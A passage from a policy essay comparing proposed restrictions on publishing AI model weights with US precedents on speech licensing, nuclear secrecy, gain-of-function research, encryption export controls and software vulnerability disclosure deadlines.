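- **Foreign sites and servers.** A US order does not bind a host in a country that refuses to cooperate, and an American user may be able to reach that host over the internet.

Critics conclude that a ban would burden honest users without stopping dangerous ones. Just Security says export controls on open-source models would likely be "porous and ineffective", and recommends choosing how to release each model according to its risks. MacCarthy answers that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse material even though some criminals ignore the law. The comparison with abuse material is closer, because people can copy images as easily as weights. Bans make this material harder to find and let the police punish people who share it, but they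 have not removed it from the internet.

The value of this partial success depends on the danger. If the main worry is thousands of petty criminals running scams, a ban that deters 90% of them prevents most of the harm. But the same ban may fail completely against a single group capable of starting a pandemic, because that group is likely to be among the other 10%. If one determined user could cause a catastrophe, enforcement after publication is therefore a poor substitute for deciding beforehand whether to publish.

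MacCarthy would close the foreign gap by cooperating with China, modeled on existing police work against child abuse networks and online scams. Such an agreement would require both governments to ban the same models, including some that one of them had allowed its own companies to publish.

### Whether weights are speech

A US law that required permission before publication would have to comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are restrictions that block publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts have not settled whether the same suspicion applies to restrictions on publishing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

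Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that the First Amendment generally does not protect the distribution of model weights. Programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. Nobody can read a list of weights and learn what its author thinks. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

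The legal scholar Salib (2024) argues that a chatbot's answers are not anyone's protected speech, because it can express almost any opinion, including many that its makers and users have never held. He accepts that a weaker protection applies when the government regulates tools that people use to speak, such as cameras and printing presses, because limits on those tools can restrict expression.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, compares limits on AI models with the export controls on encryption software that it fought in the 1990s, when it helped establish that code can be speech. An essay in Lawfare goes further and treats language models as "pure speech", because developers build them out of human expression. A court that agreed would apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that a restriction serves a compelling purpose and limits no more speech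 than necessary. Preventing a pandemic is plainly a compelling purpose, but the government would have more trouble proving that no restriction milder than withholding the weights would work.

Rozenshtein's distinction seems more persuasive for a business that downloads a model to sort invoices than for a researcher who publishes weights so that others can examine them, because interpretability researchers learn things from weights that they could not learn from a written description. A court could protect the researcher's publication and still allow limits on a dangerous commercial release.

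### The protections of *Freedman v. Maryland*

Legislators can write rules for model weights before courts settle whether weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections either way. Those protections could allow the law to survive if a court later decided that weights are speech. Otherwise, the law might be struck down, perhaps just as officials were using it to hold back a dangerous model.

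The classic list of such protections comes from a case about cinema. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to Maryland's censors, and the state convicted him even though it conceded that they would have approved the film. Under Maryland's system, an exhibitor whose film the censors rejected had to go to court himself, could not show it in the meantime and had no assurance of a quick decision. In 1965 the US Supreme Court overturned his conviction and set three conditions for a licensing system of this kind:

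1. The censor must go to court to stop a film, and must prove there that the law does not protect it.
2. The censor must decide within a short, fixed period, and any restraint before the court rules may only preserve the existing situation.
3. The court must reach a final decision promptly.

The Court reasoned that an official whose job is to censor may be less responsive than a judge to the value of free expression. Delay can also keep a film from being shown, because many exhibitors would give up on it before paying for a long lawsuit. An AI developer is in a similar position if a better model will replace its own within a year.

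A licensing law for weights could meet the conditions with a timetable. For example, a developer would have to submit its test results before publishing a model above some capability. The agency would then have 30 days to approve the release or sue, and a court would have 60 days to rule. In the earlier worked example, where a model brings 30 units of benefit over 12 months, the full 90-day delay would lose 7.5 units of that benefit. The developer would at least know the latest date for an answer.

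Current export law falls well short of this. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions under it from the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies in court. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but it has to start the lawsuit itself, and the government has no deadline for defending its decision. If model weights are speech, a licence requirement of that kind for publishing them would be very hard to defend.

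The condition about proof is the hardest one for supporters of restriction. When the evidence is inconclusive, the developer loses under a default of restriction, but the government loses under *Freedman*. In the worked example, the model that the two-month test flagged had about a 14% chance of being dangerous. If the agency has to prove that the model is more likely dangerous than not, it will lose, and the developer may publish the model even though its expected harm is 140 units and its benefit is 25.

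Congress could reduce the problem by changing what the agency must prove. A statute might allow a restriction if the agency shows at least a 5% chance of mass casualties. Judges probably would not accept so low a figure for something they regarded as speech, because a government could find a 5% chance of harm in many books about chemistry. The statute could also require the developer to run the tests and submit the results, since producing evidence is a lighter duty than having to prove the case.

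The best reply to Vagle is that adopting *Freedman*'s conditions would take away legislators' power to withhold a model when the evidence is unclear. If Rozenshtein is right that weights are mainly machine instructions, the Constitution does not require those conditions, so legislators would be giving up that power voluntarily. Nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights, whereas a censor who wrongly permits a film can still prosecute the exhibitor and stop the next showing.

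The Supreme Court also narrowed *Freedman* in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), holding that a city need not meet those conditions when it issues permits for large park events without regard to what people will say there. Reasonably clear criteria and access to a court were enough. A government could argue that a licence for weights is similar because it depends on what a model can do, not on the opinions it expresses. That argument fits better when a model is tested on breaking into a simulated network than when it answers questions about viruses and the government restricts it because of the information in those answers.

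Legislators could accept most of Vagle's advice without settling this dispute. A short deadline, written reasons and quick access to a judge would require little of the government, and would have addressed many of the complaints about the Fable 5 order. His approach to the burden of proof has a more serious drawback. A statute could place the burden on the government for most models and on the developer only for models above a specified danger level. It could also shift the burden back to the government if a court finds that weights are speech.

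## Default openness and default secrecy in science

The United States already applies both defaults to scientific knowledge. University research is open unless an official classifies it, while nuclear weapon designs are secret unless an official releases them. Separate rules cover other government secrets and research on dangerous pathogens.

| Subject | Default | What changes it | Who decides | Record of the decision |
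|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federally funded university research | Open | Classification | The agency that pays for the work | The terms of the grant |
| Nuclear weapons information | Secret | Declassification | The Energy Department | A list of declassified facts |
| Other government information | Unclassified if there is significant doubt | Expected damage to national security | An authorised official | A marking with the reason and a release date |
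| Pathogen research (2026 policy) | Eligible for federal money | A risk of making a pathogen more dangerous | The researcher, the university and an outside board | Signed statements and a yearly public report |

### Research that stays open unless an agency classifies it

In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet bloc was collecting military technology from universities. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study, and Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, chaired the panel. It concluded in 1982 that a lot of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but little of it through universities or open scientific communication.

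Under President Reagan's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called NSDD-189, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". An agency that wants to control the results for national security reasons must classify them rather than ask researchers to keep unclassified work secret. The agency must consider classification before it awards a grant, so a university can usually turn down secret work before hiring anyone, though agencies also review existing grants periodically.

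NSDD-189 covers only research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. It excludes proprietary research and industrial development, and it allows any restriction that a statute provides for, including export controls. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that the directive and its cover memorandum left the administration a loophole for renewing controls.

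### Nuclear secrets and the *Progressive* case

Congress chose the opposite default for nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, all data about designing, making or using nuclear weapons, or about producing plutonium and enriched uranium, are "Restricted Data" unless officials have declassified them. Lawyers call these data "born secret" because they are restricted even if nobody has marked a document as secret. Officials may declassify them if publication would not pose an undue risk to the country's defence.

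The Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rules apply even to people who have never worked for the government. In 1979 the government tried to enforce them against *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had written an article for the magazine explaining the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb, which he had worked out from public documents, interviews and tours of weapons plants. He and his editors wanted to show that secrecy was stifling public debate. The Energy Department obtained a copy before publication and asked the magazine to remove the technical parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

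Judge Robert Warren blocked publication in March 1979. He accepted that the article was not a guide to building a bomb at home, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster. He weighed the two possible mistakes much as economists weigh irreversible decisions. Wrongly stopping the article would restrict free speech, perhaps only for a time, while wrongly allowing it could contribute to a nuclear war.

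The order lasted about six months. While the magazine appealed, other people showed they could find the same information. One researcher found mistakenly declassified weapons reports on the open shelves of a public library at Los Alamos. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described the principle in a letter to a senator, and a Madison newspaper printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November. No appeals court ruled on whether the government can constitutionally treat a private citizen's own deductions as secret.

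Under the act, the government quickly won against a magazine that had let officials see its article, but it had no practical way to stop everyone else who could reach the same conclusion. This was a hard test for the law because Morland's subject was a general idea that a determined amateur could piece together. The outcome is weaker evidence about whether the law can keep detailed engineering data secret, since such data are much harder to deduce.

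### Government secrets with a release date

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, covers most US government secrets (White House, *Classified National Security Information*, 2009). It was still in force in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises classification.

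An official may classify information only if the government owns, produces or controls it, and only if the official can describe the damage that disclosure would do. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the official must leave the information unclassified. An official who does classify information must set a date or event for its release. The Federation of American Scientists named as one of the order's main features the principle that nothing may remain classified indefinitely.

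Records of permanent historical value open automatically at the end of the year in which they become 25 years old, even if nobody has reviewed them. Agencies can keep a record closed longer if it falls under one of nine exemptions, which cover subjects such as confidential sources, codes, war plans and weapons of mass destruction. The order does not override the Atomic Energy Act, so Restricted Data stay secret regardless of age.

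In practice, officials rarely consider whether there is significant doubt. In fiscal year 2016 they made 39,240 original classification decisions and 55.2 million derivative ones, according to infoDOCKET's *National Archives Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report* (2017). A derivative decision applies an earlier judgement to a new document, often by looking up the subject in a classification guide. There were about 1,400 derivative decisions for every original one, so one mistaken judgement could spread to many documents.

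The guides themselves are often poor. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) describes an inspection of nine guides from three agencies. Eight had some fault, and three either gave no specific reasons for classifying information or left too much of the decision to the person using the guide. Nine guides are too few to represent the whole government, but missing reasons are a serious fault, because a later official cannot easily tell whether a reason still applies if nobody wrote it down.

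Automatic release also involves a lot of manual work, since agencies check old records for exempt material before opening them. ISOO (2005) estimated that agencies had reviewed 1.4 billion pages since October 1995. In fiscal 2016 they reviewed 102.2 million pages and declassified 43.9 million, or 43%. Those figures include some reviews outside the automatic programme, so they do not give its exact release rate, but the 25-year limit clearly does not open every record to the public.

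People can request a particular record sooner and appeal if an agency refuses. More than 1,200 appeals were pending in August 2026, over half of them because an agency had missed the deadline for a first response or a final decision. The records stay closed in the meantime. ISOO has told the appeals panel to send some of these cases back to the agencies and to look for rulings that could settle several appeals at once.

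### The bird flu papers

Biologists sometimes give a virus or bacterium new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily, so they can learn how it might evolve or how to treat it. Policymakers call this gain-of-function research. It usually counts as fundamental research, so under NSDD-189 scientists may publish it freely unless an agency has classified it.

In 2011 two teams announced that they had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. Ron Fouchier led one team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin, both with US government funding. A federal biosecurity advisory board reviewed their papers only after the teams had finished the experiments and submitted the results to journals.

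The board first recommended publishing the papers without some of the details. That required a system for deciding which scientists and health officials could see the missing details and for delivering them lawfully, and none existed. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) recounts that the board then had to choose between publishing in full and not publishing at all. In March 2012 the board supported publishing revised versions of both papers, though it was divided over Fouchier's, and journals printed them that spring and summer. The Dutch government had separately required Fouchier to get an export licence.

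By the time the board saw the papers, the viruses existed, other scientists knew the main result, and reviewers had copies of the text. An earlier review could have changed the experiments or prepared a way to share the details. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, the researchers themselves halted their work for about a year to give others time to discuss it.

In March 2012, officials moved the review earlier with a policy that required agencies to look for dangerous projects among the research they funded and, where necessary, agree on a plan to reduce the risk. FAS notes that an agency could classify the research or end its funding if milder measures were not enough. The policy covered only research on 15 listed pathogens and toxins.

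### The search for a definition

In October 2014 the government went further and stopped funding new projects that could make influenza, SARS or MERS more harmful or more transmissible. BioWorld's *Regulatory front* (2014) reported that the government also encouraged scientists already doing such work to pause. The pause initially affected 21 projects. Agency heads could exempt a project that was urgently needed for public health or national security, and over the next three years the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, let 10 of the 21 continue. Some of these developed mice that could catch MERS, which researchers needed to test treatments. The exemptions kept useful work going, but a definition that requires them for almost half the projects it covers is probably too broad.

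The 2017 framework that replaced the pause was much narrower. A proposal went to a special panel at the health department if the work could reasonably be expected to create or use an enhanced pathogen that was likely to both spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious disease. The agency that wanted to fund the work decided whether a proposal met this description.

The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) says that only "a handful" of proposals reached the panel and complains that it allowed almost all of them. The magazine also says the panel should have reviewed US-funded experiments on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology but never did. NIH has maintained that those experiments did not meet the definition.

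The low number of reviews is weak evidence for either side of this dispute, because nobody systematically checked the proposals that funders had decided not to refer. Perhaps very few projects were dangerous enough to need review, or perhaps funders failed to refer some that were.

In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy. It required special review for more studies than before, but fewer than an earlier proposal would have, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Researchers had to identify their own risky projects and notify their funding agency, according to The Dispatch. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the government's approach, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that he would give the policy an A minus. He found it clearer and more specific than the old guidance, but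 was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects.

On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes the policy as introduced and then quickly rescinded. There is therefore almost no record from which to judge it.

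Trump's order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to write new rules, but they took more than 14 months. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that agencies paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, a slow-spreading, treatable disease. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, experts warned when Trump signed the order that its wording was vague enough to cover such work.

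### The 2026 policy

The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. Earlier policies mostly required a review of dangerous projects, but this one bans federal funding for them. It replaces the lists of pathogens with a two-part test:

1. The research aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, or recreating an extinct one.
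2. The research could have "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals.

Many ordinary studies of drug resistance might meet the first condition, so the second, which depends largely on judgement, has to separate them from the dangerous ones. Lipsitch was less pleased this time, saying the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in safer laboratories and training, because a ban could block research needed to detect, prevent and treat disease.

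Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the change because no list can cover everything biologists may create. In *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), RAND asks agencies to adopt objective, defined criteria for the banned category. These two aims are compatible if agencies publish criteria for common cases and leave unusual ones to experts.

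Scientists who apply for federal life sciences money must now state in writing whether their proposed research meets the definition, and their university must confirm the answer. If the research might meet it, the scientist and a university committee assess the risks and benefits, and a new outside board reviews the project before an agency can fund it. The board is supposed to answer within 90 days "to the extent practicable", so a slow review could delay a harmless project.

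The policy partly addresses the old problem of projects that nobody referred. The board may audit up to 25% of scientists' declarations that their work is not covered. If scientists submitted 1,000 declarations and 10 were wrong, a random audit of a quarter of them would have about a 94% chance of including at least one of the 10, but would miss seven or eight on average. An AI regulator could use the same method to check models that developers had classed as low-risk, such as those in DeepSeek's lowest tier.

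Officials were supposed to set up the new system's board by 18 October 2026 and issue detailed guidance by 17 November, but neither had been widely reported by the end of that month. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects paused until both exist, so even a harmless project can't be cleared before then.

### Where the comparison with model weights fails

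The government enforces its pathogen policy mainly by threatening to withhold funding. A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. According to the policy, stopping all such research, including privately funded work, would take further legislation. The leading AI companies mostly pay for their own models, so a similar funding condition would have little effect on them. Ordinary classification would not cover their models either, unless the government owned, produced or controlled the weights. Of the systems described here, only the Atomic Energy Act clearly covers information that private people produce for themselves.

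Weights are also harder to work out independently than the idea in Morland's article. Charles Hansen could deduce a physical principle by reading, but nobody can deduce 2.8 trillion numbers that way. Someone who wants a particular model has to obtain a copy, though a competitor who only wants to match its abilities has to train another. A model may therefore stay secret while its abilities become common. Open-weight models trail closed ones by months, so a 25-year limit would keep the weights private long after most people had lost interest in them.

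AI developers can let approved users run a model without giving them the weights, whereas the advisory board in 2012 could not find a workable way to give the redacted details only to people who needed them. But published weights may be more immediately useful to a criminal than a scientific paper, because someone who downloads a model can question it the same day, while a reader of the bird flu papers needed a laboratory and years of training to repeat the work.

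The best time for a review also differs. Virologists can often predict from a proposal what an experiment might create, so a review beforehand can prevent a dangerous virus from being made. An AI developer cannot test a model's abilities until the model is at least partly trained, so the main review has to come between training and publication. The developer can still choose the reviewers and arrange restricted access before training begins, so that there is an option besides full publication and secrecy.

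The 2026 policy treats computer models more leniently than laboratory work. It allows purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign institution or person of concern is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will only convene a group to monitor AI in biology. A university could therefore use federal money to train a model that designs viruses and publish its weights without going to the new board, but would need the board's approval before making a virus that might meet the definition.

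## Encryption controls and the disclosure of software flaws

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, American companies needed a licence to export strong encryption. By 2000, anyone in the United States could publish encryption code online after notifying the government. The government dropped most of its restrictions on encryption within a decade, whereas nuclear weapons data have been secret by default since 1946.

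### Encryption as a weapon

Banks, shops and messaging apps now depend on encryption, but for most of the twentieth century its main users were soldiers, diplomats and spies. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, would learn less if foreigners could buy encryption products it could not break. The government therefore put strong encryption on the United States Munitions List, alongside weapons, as SAN recounts.

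Exporters of encryption software had to apply to the State Department for a licence, although Americans could use any encryption within the United States. From 1992, officials readily approved mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are about a trillion possible 40-bit keys and about 3 × 10³⁸ possible 128-bit keys. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, produced a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else.

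US export rules could treat the same encryption code differently on paper and on disk. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Philip Karn export a book that contained encryption code but not a floppy disk with the same code, even though a foreign reader could type the code in from the book.

### Bernstein's case

Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it online. According to SAN, the rules required him to register as an arms dealer and get a licence first, or risk civil and criminal penalties. He sued, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that his code was speech under the First Amendment.

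That November, President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list for goods with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce rules were looser, but Bernstein still needed a licence to post strong encryption code on the internet, so he continued his case against the new rules. In his order, Clinton said the government controlled encryption software for what it does, not for the information in it. He also argued that exports could harm national security even if foreign companies sold comparable products, in effect rejecting marginal risk as the test.

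In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the restrictions on publishing were unconstitutional. The court then withdrew that opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and a lower court dismissed the case a few years later on procedural grounds. No appeals court gave a final ruling on whether the government could require Bernstein to get a licence, so the 1999 opinion is not a binding precedent for AI developers who want to publish weights.

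### Why the default changed

Under the January 2000 rules, companies could sell retail encryption products of any strength to most foreign buyers after a single government review. Anyone could publish source code that was free for others to use, as long as they sent the government a copy or the web address by the time they posted it. They did not have to wait for a reply. Since 2021, publishers have needed to send this notice only for non-standard encryption. Sanctions on particular countries and buyers still apply.

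SAN credits the courts with forcing the government to loosen its encryption controls. The dates partly support this, because the White House announced the new policy in September 1999, four months after the panel's ruling in Bernstein's case. But Bernstein wanted to publish source code, and the government also freed finished commercial products for export, which no court had ordered it to do.

The lawsuits probably had more influence on the rule for source code, and foreign competition and commercial lobbying on the rule for products, though nobody can separate these causes precisely. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999, so a foreign bank that could not buy strong American software could often buy strong encryption from another country. American software companies complained that they were losing these sales, and more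 than half of the House of Representatives co-sponsored a bill to relax the controls. Online shopping had also given millions of ordinary people a reason to want strong encryption.

### Weak encryption that outlived the rules

The controls harmed foreign customers first. In 1995 a French student broke the encryption on a message from Netscape's export version in eight days, using about 120 computers.

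Americans were exposed later because many websites kept supporting the weak export versions long after 2000 so that old browsers could still connect. In 2015 researchers revealed two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that exploited this. An attacker who could intercept a connection tricked the browser and the website into using export-strength encryption, even though both supported stronger encryption, and then broke it. For FREAK, an attacker could break a key within hours using about $100 of rented computing. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable to Logjam when the researchers announced it.

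These were demonstrations, so we can't tell from them how many people criminals or spies attacked in this way. The benefits of the controls are just as hard to measure, because the messages that the NSA read as a result are secret. But any rule that makes companies build a deliberately weaker product carries a similar risk, since other people's systems may continue to accept that product after the rule has ended.

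Encryption is easier to release safely than a powerful AI model. It mainly protects the person who uses it, and the government mainly lost access to other people's messages when it was released. A model that can break into hospital networks can harm people who never chose to use it, so the mild consequences of releasing encryption are weak evidence that releasing such a model would be safe.

### A default with a deadline

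When a researcher finds a security flaw in a program, the vendor (the company or volunteers who maintain the program) can use that information to write a fix, but an attacker can use it to break in. Most researchers now tell the vendor privately and publish the details after a fixed period, so the flaw becomes public by default.

In October 2000, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, adopted a 45-day deadline for publishing them. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps the deadline and applies it whether or not a fix exists. The centre may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw or the threat is especially serious. It allows more time if the fix requires changes to a technical standard or the core of an operating system, and it may decide not to publish a report. CERT/CC explains that researchers who see no responsible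 way to publish often release flaws themselves to force vendors to act.

There is evidence that publishing a software flaw pushes vendors to fix it sooner. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment once the flaw was public. Publication also helps attackers. Bilge and Dumitraș (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, used records from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before they were disclosed. After disclosure, the number of attacks using these flaws rose by a factor of up to 100,000. A disclosure deadline can make vendors work faster and still hurt people who have not installed the fix when the details come out. Both studies predate AI systems that can find flaws and write attacks.

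### How often vendors meet the deadline

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, used a longer deadline than CERT/CC's. Under its *90+30 policy*, a vendor had 90 days to release a fix, and the team published the details 30 days after the fix so that users had time to install it. A vendor that needed slightly longer could ask for 14 extra days. If attackers were already exploiting the flaw, the vendor had only seven days to fix it.

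According to Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the 90-day deadline had passed by 3 November 2026 for 46 of the flaws the team had reported that year. Vendors had fixed 37 of these in time and three late, and had not yet fixed the other six. Five of those six were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, so the team's connection with Google had not guaranteed prompt fixes.

Vendors fixed 21 of the 46 flaws within 60 days and 15 within 30. At that pace, two-thirds of the flaws would have missed a 30-day deadline, though some vendors might have worked faster if the deadline had been shorter. Project Zero usually does not know when a fix reaches users' devices.

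### Shorter deadlines in response to AI

On 13 November 2026, Project Zero replaced this policy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. It now publishes the details 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the vendor has fixed it, and no longer allows an extra month for users to install the fix. The deadline will drop to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

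Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) lists three exceptions. Flaws that attackers already exploit come under a separate Google policy, and Project Zero may publish early if someone else has revealed the details or if the vendor asks it to. The team may still allow more time for hardware flaws, as it did for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. It does not vary the deadline with a flaw's severity, because severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find the flaw.

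The team gives three reasons for the change, all of which involve language models. Attackers are now more likely to discover the same flaw during the secret period. They can also work out an attack from a published fix almost immediately, so withholding the details for another month achieves little. And the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, which leaves it no time to argue with each vendor about whether a flaw counts as fixed. The last reason fits Kaplow's argument that rules are more useful when similar cases come up often.

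The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes several cases from security researcher Himanshu Anand. When he reported a flaw in an online shop that let people buy goods for nothing, he learned that ten others had reported it in the previous six weeks. He later used a language model to turn a fix for React, a popular tool for building websites, into a working attack in half an hour. In another case, someone who found a flaw in the Linux operating system agreed to keep it secret for five days, but other people independently found and published the same kind of flaw within hours. These striking examples do not show how often people find the same flaw.

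An invented example shows how the risk of rediscovery affects the choice of deadline. If attackers have a 0.2% chance each day of finding a flaw, they have about a 16% chance of finding it within 90 days. If the daily chance is 1%, the 90-day chance is about 60%, and a vendor that fixes the flaw in 30 days cuts it to about 26%. But if the vendor needs 90 days even under a shorter deadline, publishing on day 30 gives every attacker the details 60 days before the fix. A shorter deadline therefore helps only if enough vendors can fix flaws faster.

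Vendors raised this problem when Project Zero consulted them. They warned that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws, that a harsh deadline could make them fix flaws reported by Project Zero before more serious ones reported by others, and that some vendors might stop trying. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who warned that software maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". Project Zero responded to the vendors by phasing in the change over more than a year.

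### Reports that nobody has time to fix

Anthropic is moving faster than Google. From 1 January 2027, it will publish serious flaws found by its Claude models 30 days after reporting them, and other flaws after 45 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. The limit for flaws that attackers already exploit stays at seven days. Anthropic's previous policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026), set a usual limit of 90 days and committed the company to sending reports no faster than maintainers could handle them.

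By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects, and maintainers had fixed 97, or 6%, according to figures quoted by Openwall (2026). By 2 November it had reported 5,087, and maintainers had fixed 629, or 12%, according to Anthropic (2026). Many reports were recent, and 3,225 had gone to maintainers without an outside check and may include false alarms. Even so, the number of reported flaws without a known fix grew from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500 in just over five months.

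Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days on serious flaws that had passed its 90-day deadline. Anthropic also sends a suggested fix with its reports where possible. This may help more than an earlier deadline, which would not enable a volunteer with 50 unanswered reports to work through them any faster.

OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves disclosure timelines open-ended because the company expected its models to find more complex flaws that would take longer to fix. This gives maintainers more time, but if a vendor ignores a report, there is no fixed date on which users will find out about the flaw.

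| Organisation | Usual deadline | Flaws that attackers already exploit | When it may allow longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Usually sooner | The fix changes a standard or a core part of an operating system |
| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 30 by 2028 | A separate Google policy | Rare hardware flaws |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days if serious, 45 if not | 7 days | The software is hard to update, or the fix changes a specification |
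| OpenAI, 2025 policy | None | No fixed limit | Not applicable |

### When the government finds the flaw

Governments also look for flaws, and often want to keep them secret. A US intelligence agency can use a flaw unknown to the vendor to break into a foreign ministry's computers, but a foreign agency that finds the same flaw can break into American computers. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide which flaws to keep secret. The White House published the rules for this process in November 2017.

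The VEP has a presumption in favour of telling the vendor. An agency that wants to keep a flaw has to show an overriding interest in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. Representatives of ten departments and agencies decide:

- the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury
- the Central Intelligence Agency
- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI)
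- the Office of Management and Budget

The NSA takes part through the Defense Department and also runs the secretariat. The representatives try to agree, and if they can't, they take a majority vote. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council. If the representatives decide to keep a flaw secret, they reconsider the decision every year.

An agency can keep a flaw out of the vote if the agency learned of it under an agreement with a foreign government or a private company that forbids disclosure. In 2016 the FBI paid outsiders to unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone, then said it had not bought the technical details and so had nothing to submit. An agency can therefore avoid the presumption of disclosure through the terms on which it buys a hacking tool.

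The public has little evidence about how the VEP works in practice. According to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the government disclosed 39 flaws to vendors or the public in fiscal year 2023, including ten it had considered in earlier years and then reconsidered. ODNI did not know how many of these flaws vendors had fixed, because intelligence agencies do not collect that information. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains that the numbers of flaws submitted and excluded go to Congress in a classified report. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how strong the presumption of disclosure was that year. It would have been strong if agencies submitted 45 flaws, but weak if they submitted 400.

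A government can also lose control of a flaw it keeps secret. The NSA used a hacking tool known as EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years, and reportedly told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that the tool had been stolen. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later, and in May other attackers used it to spread WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. Many organisations had still not installed the fix.

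*After the Flood* (Daniel 2026, with Jason Healey) argues that the VEP must change because AI will discover so many flaws. If other countries' models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws, a flaw kept secret is useful for less time and more dangerous to leave unfixed. A vote that takes weeks would also be too slow if agencies had thousands of flaws to consider.

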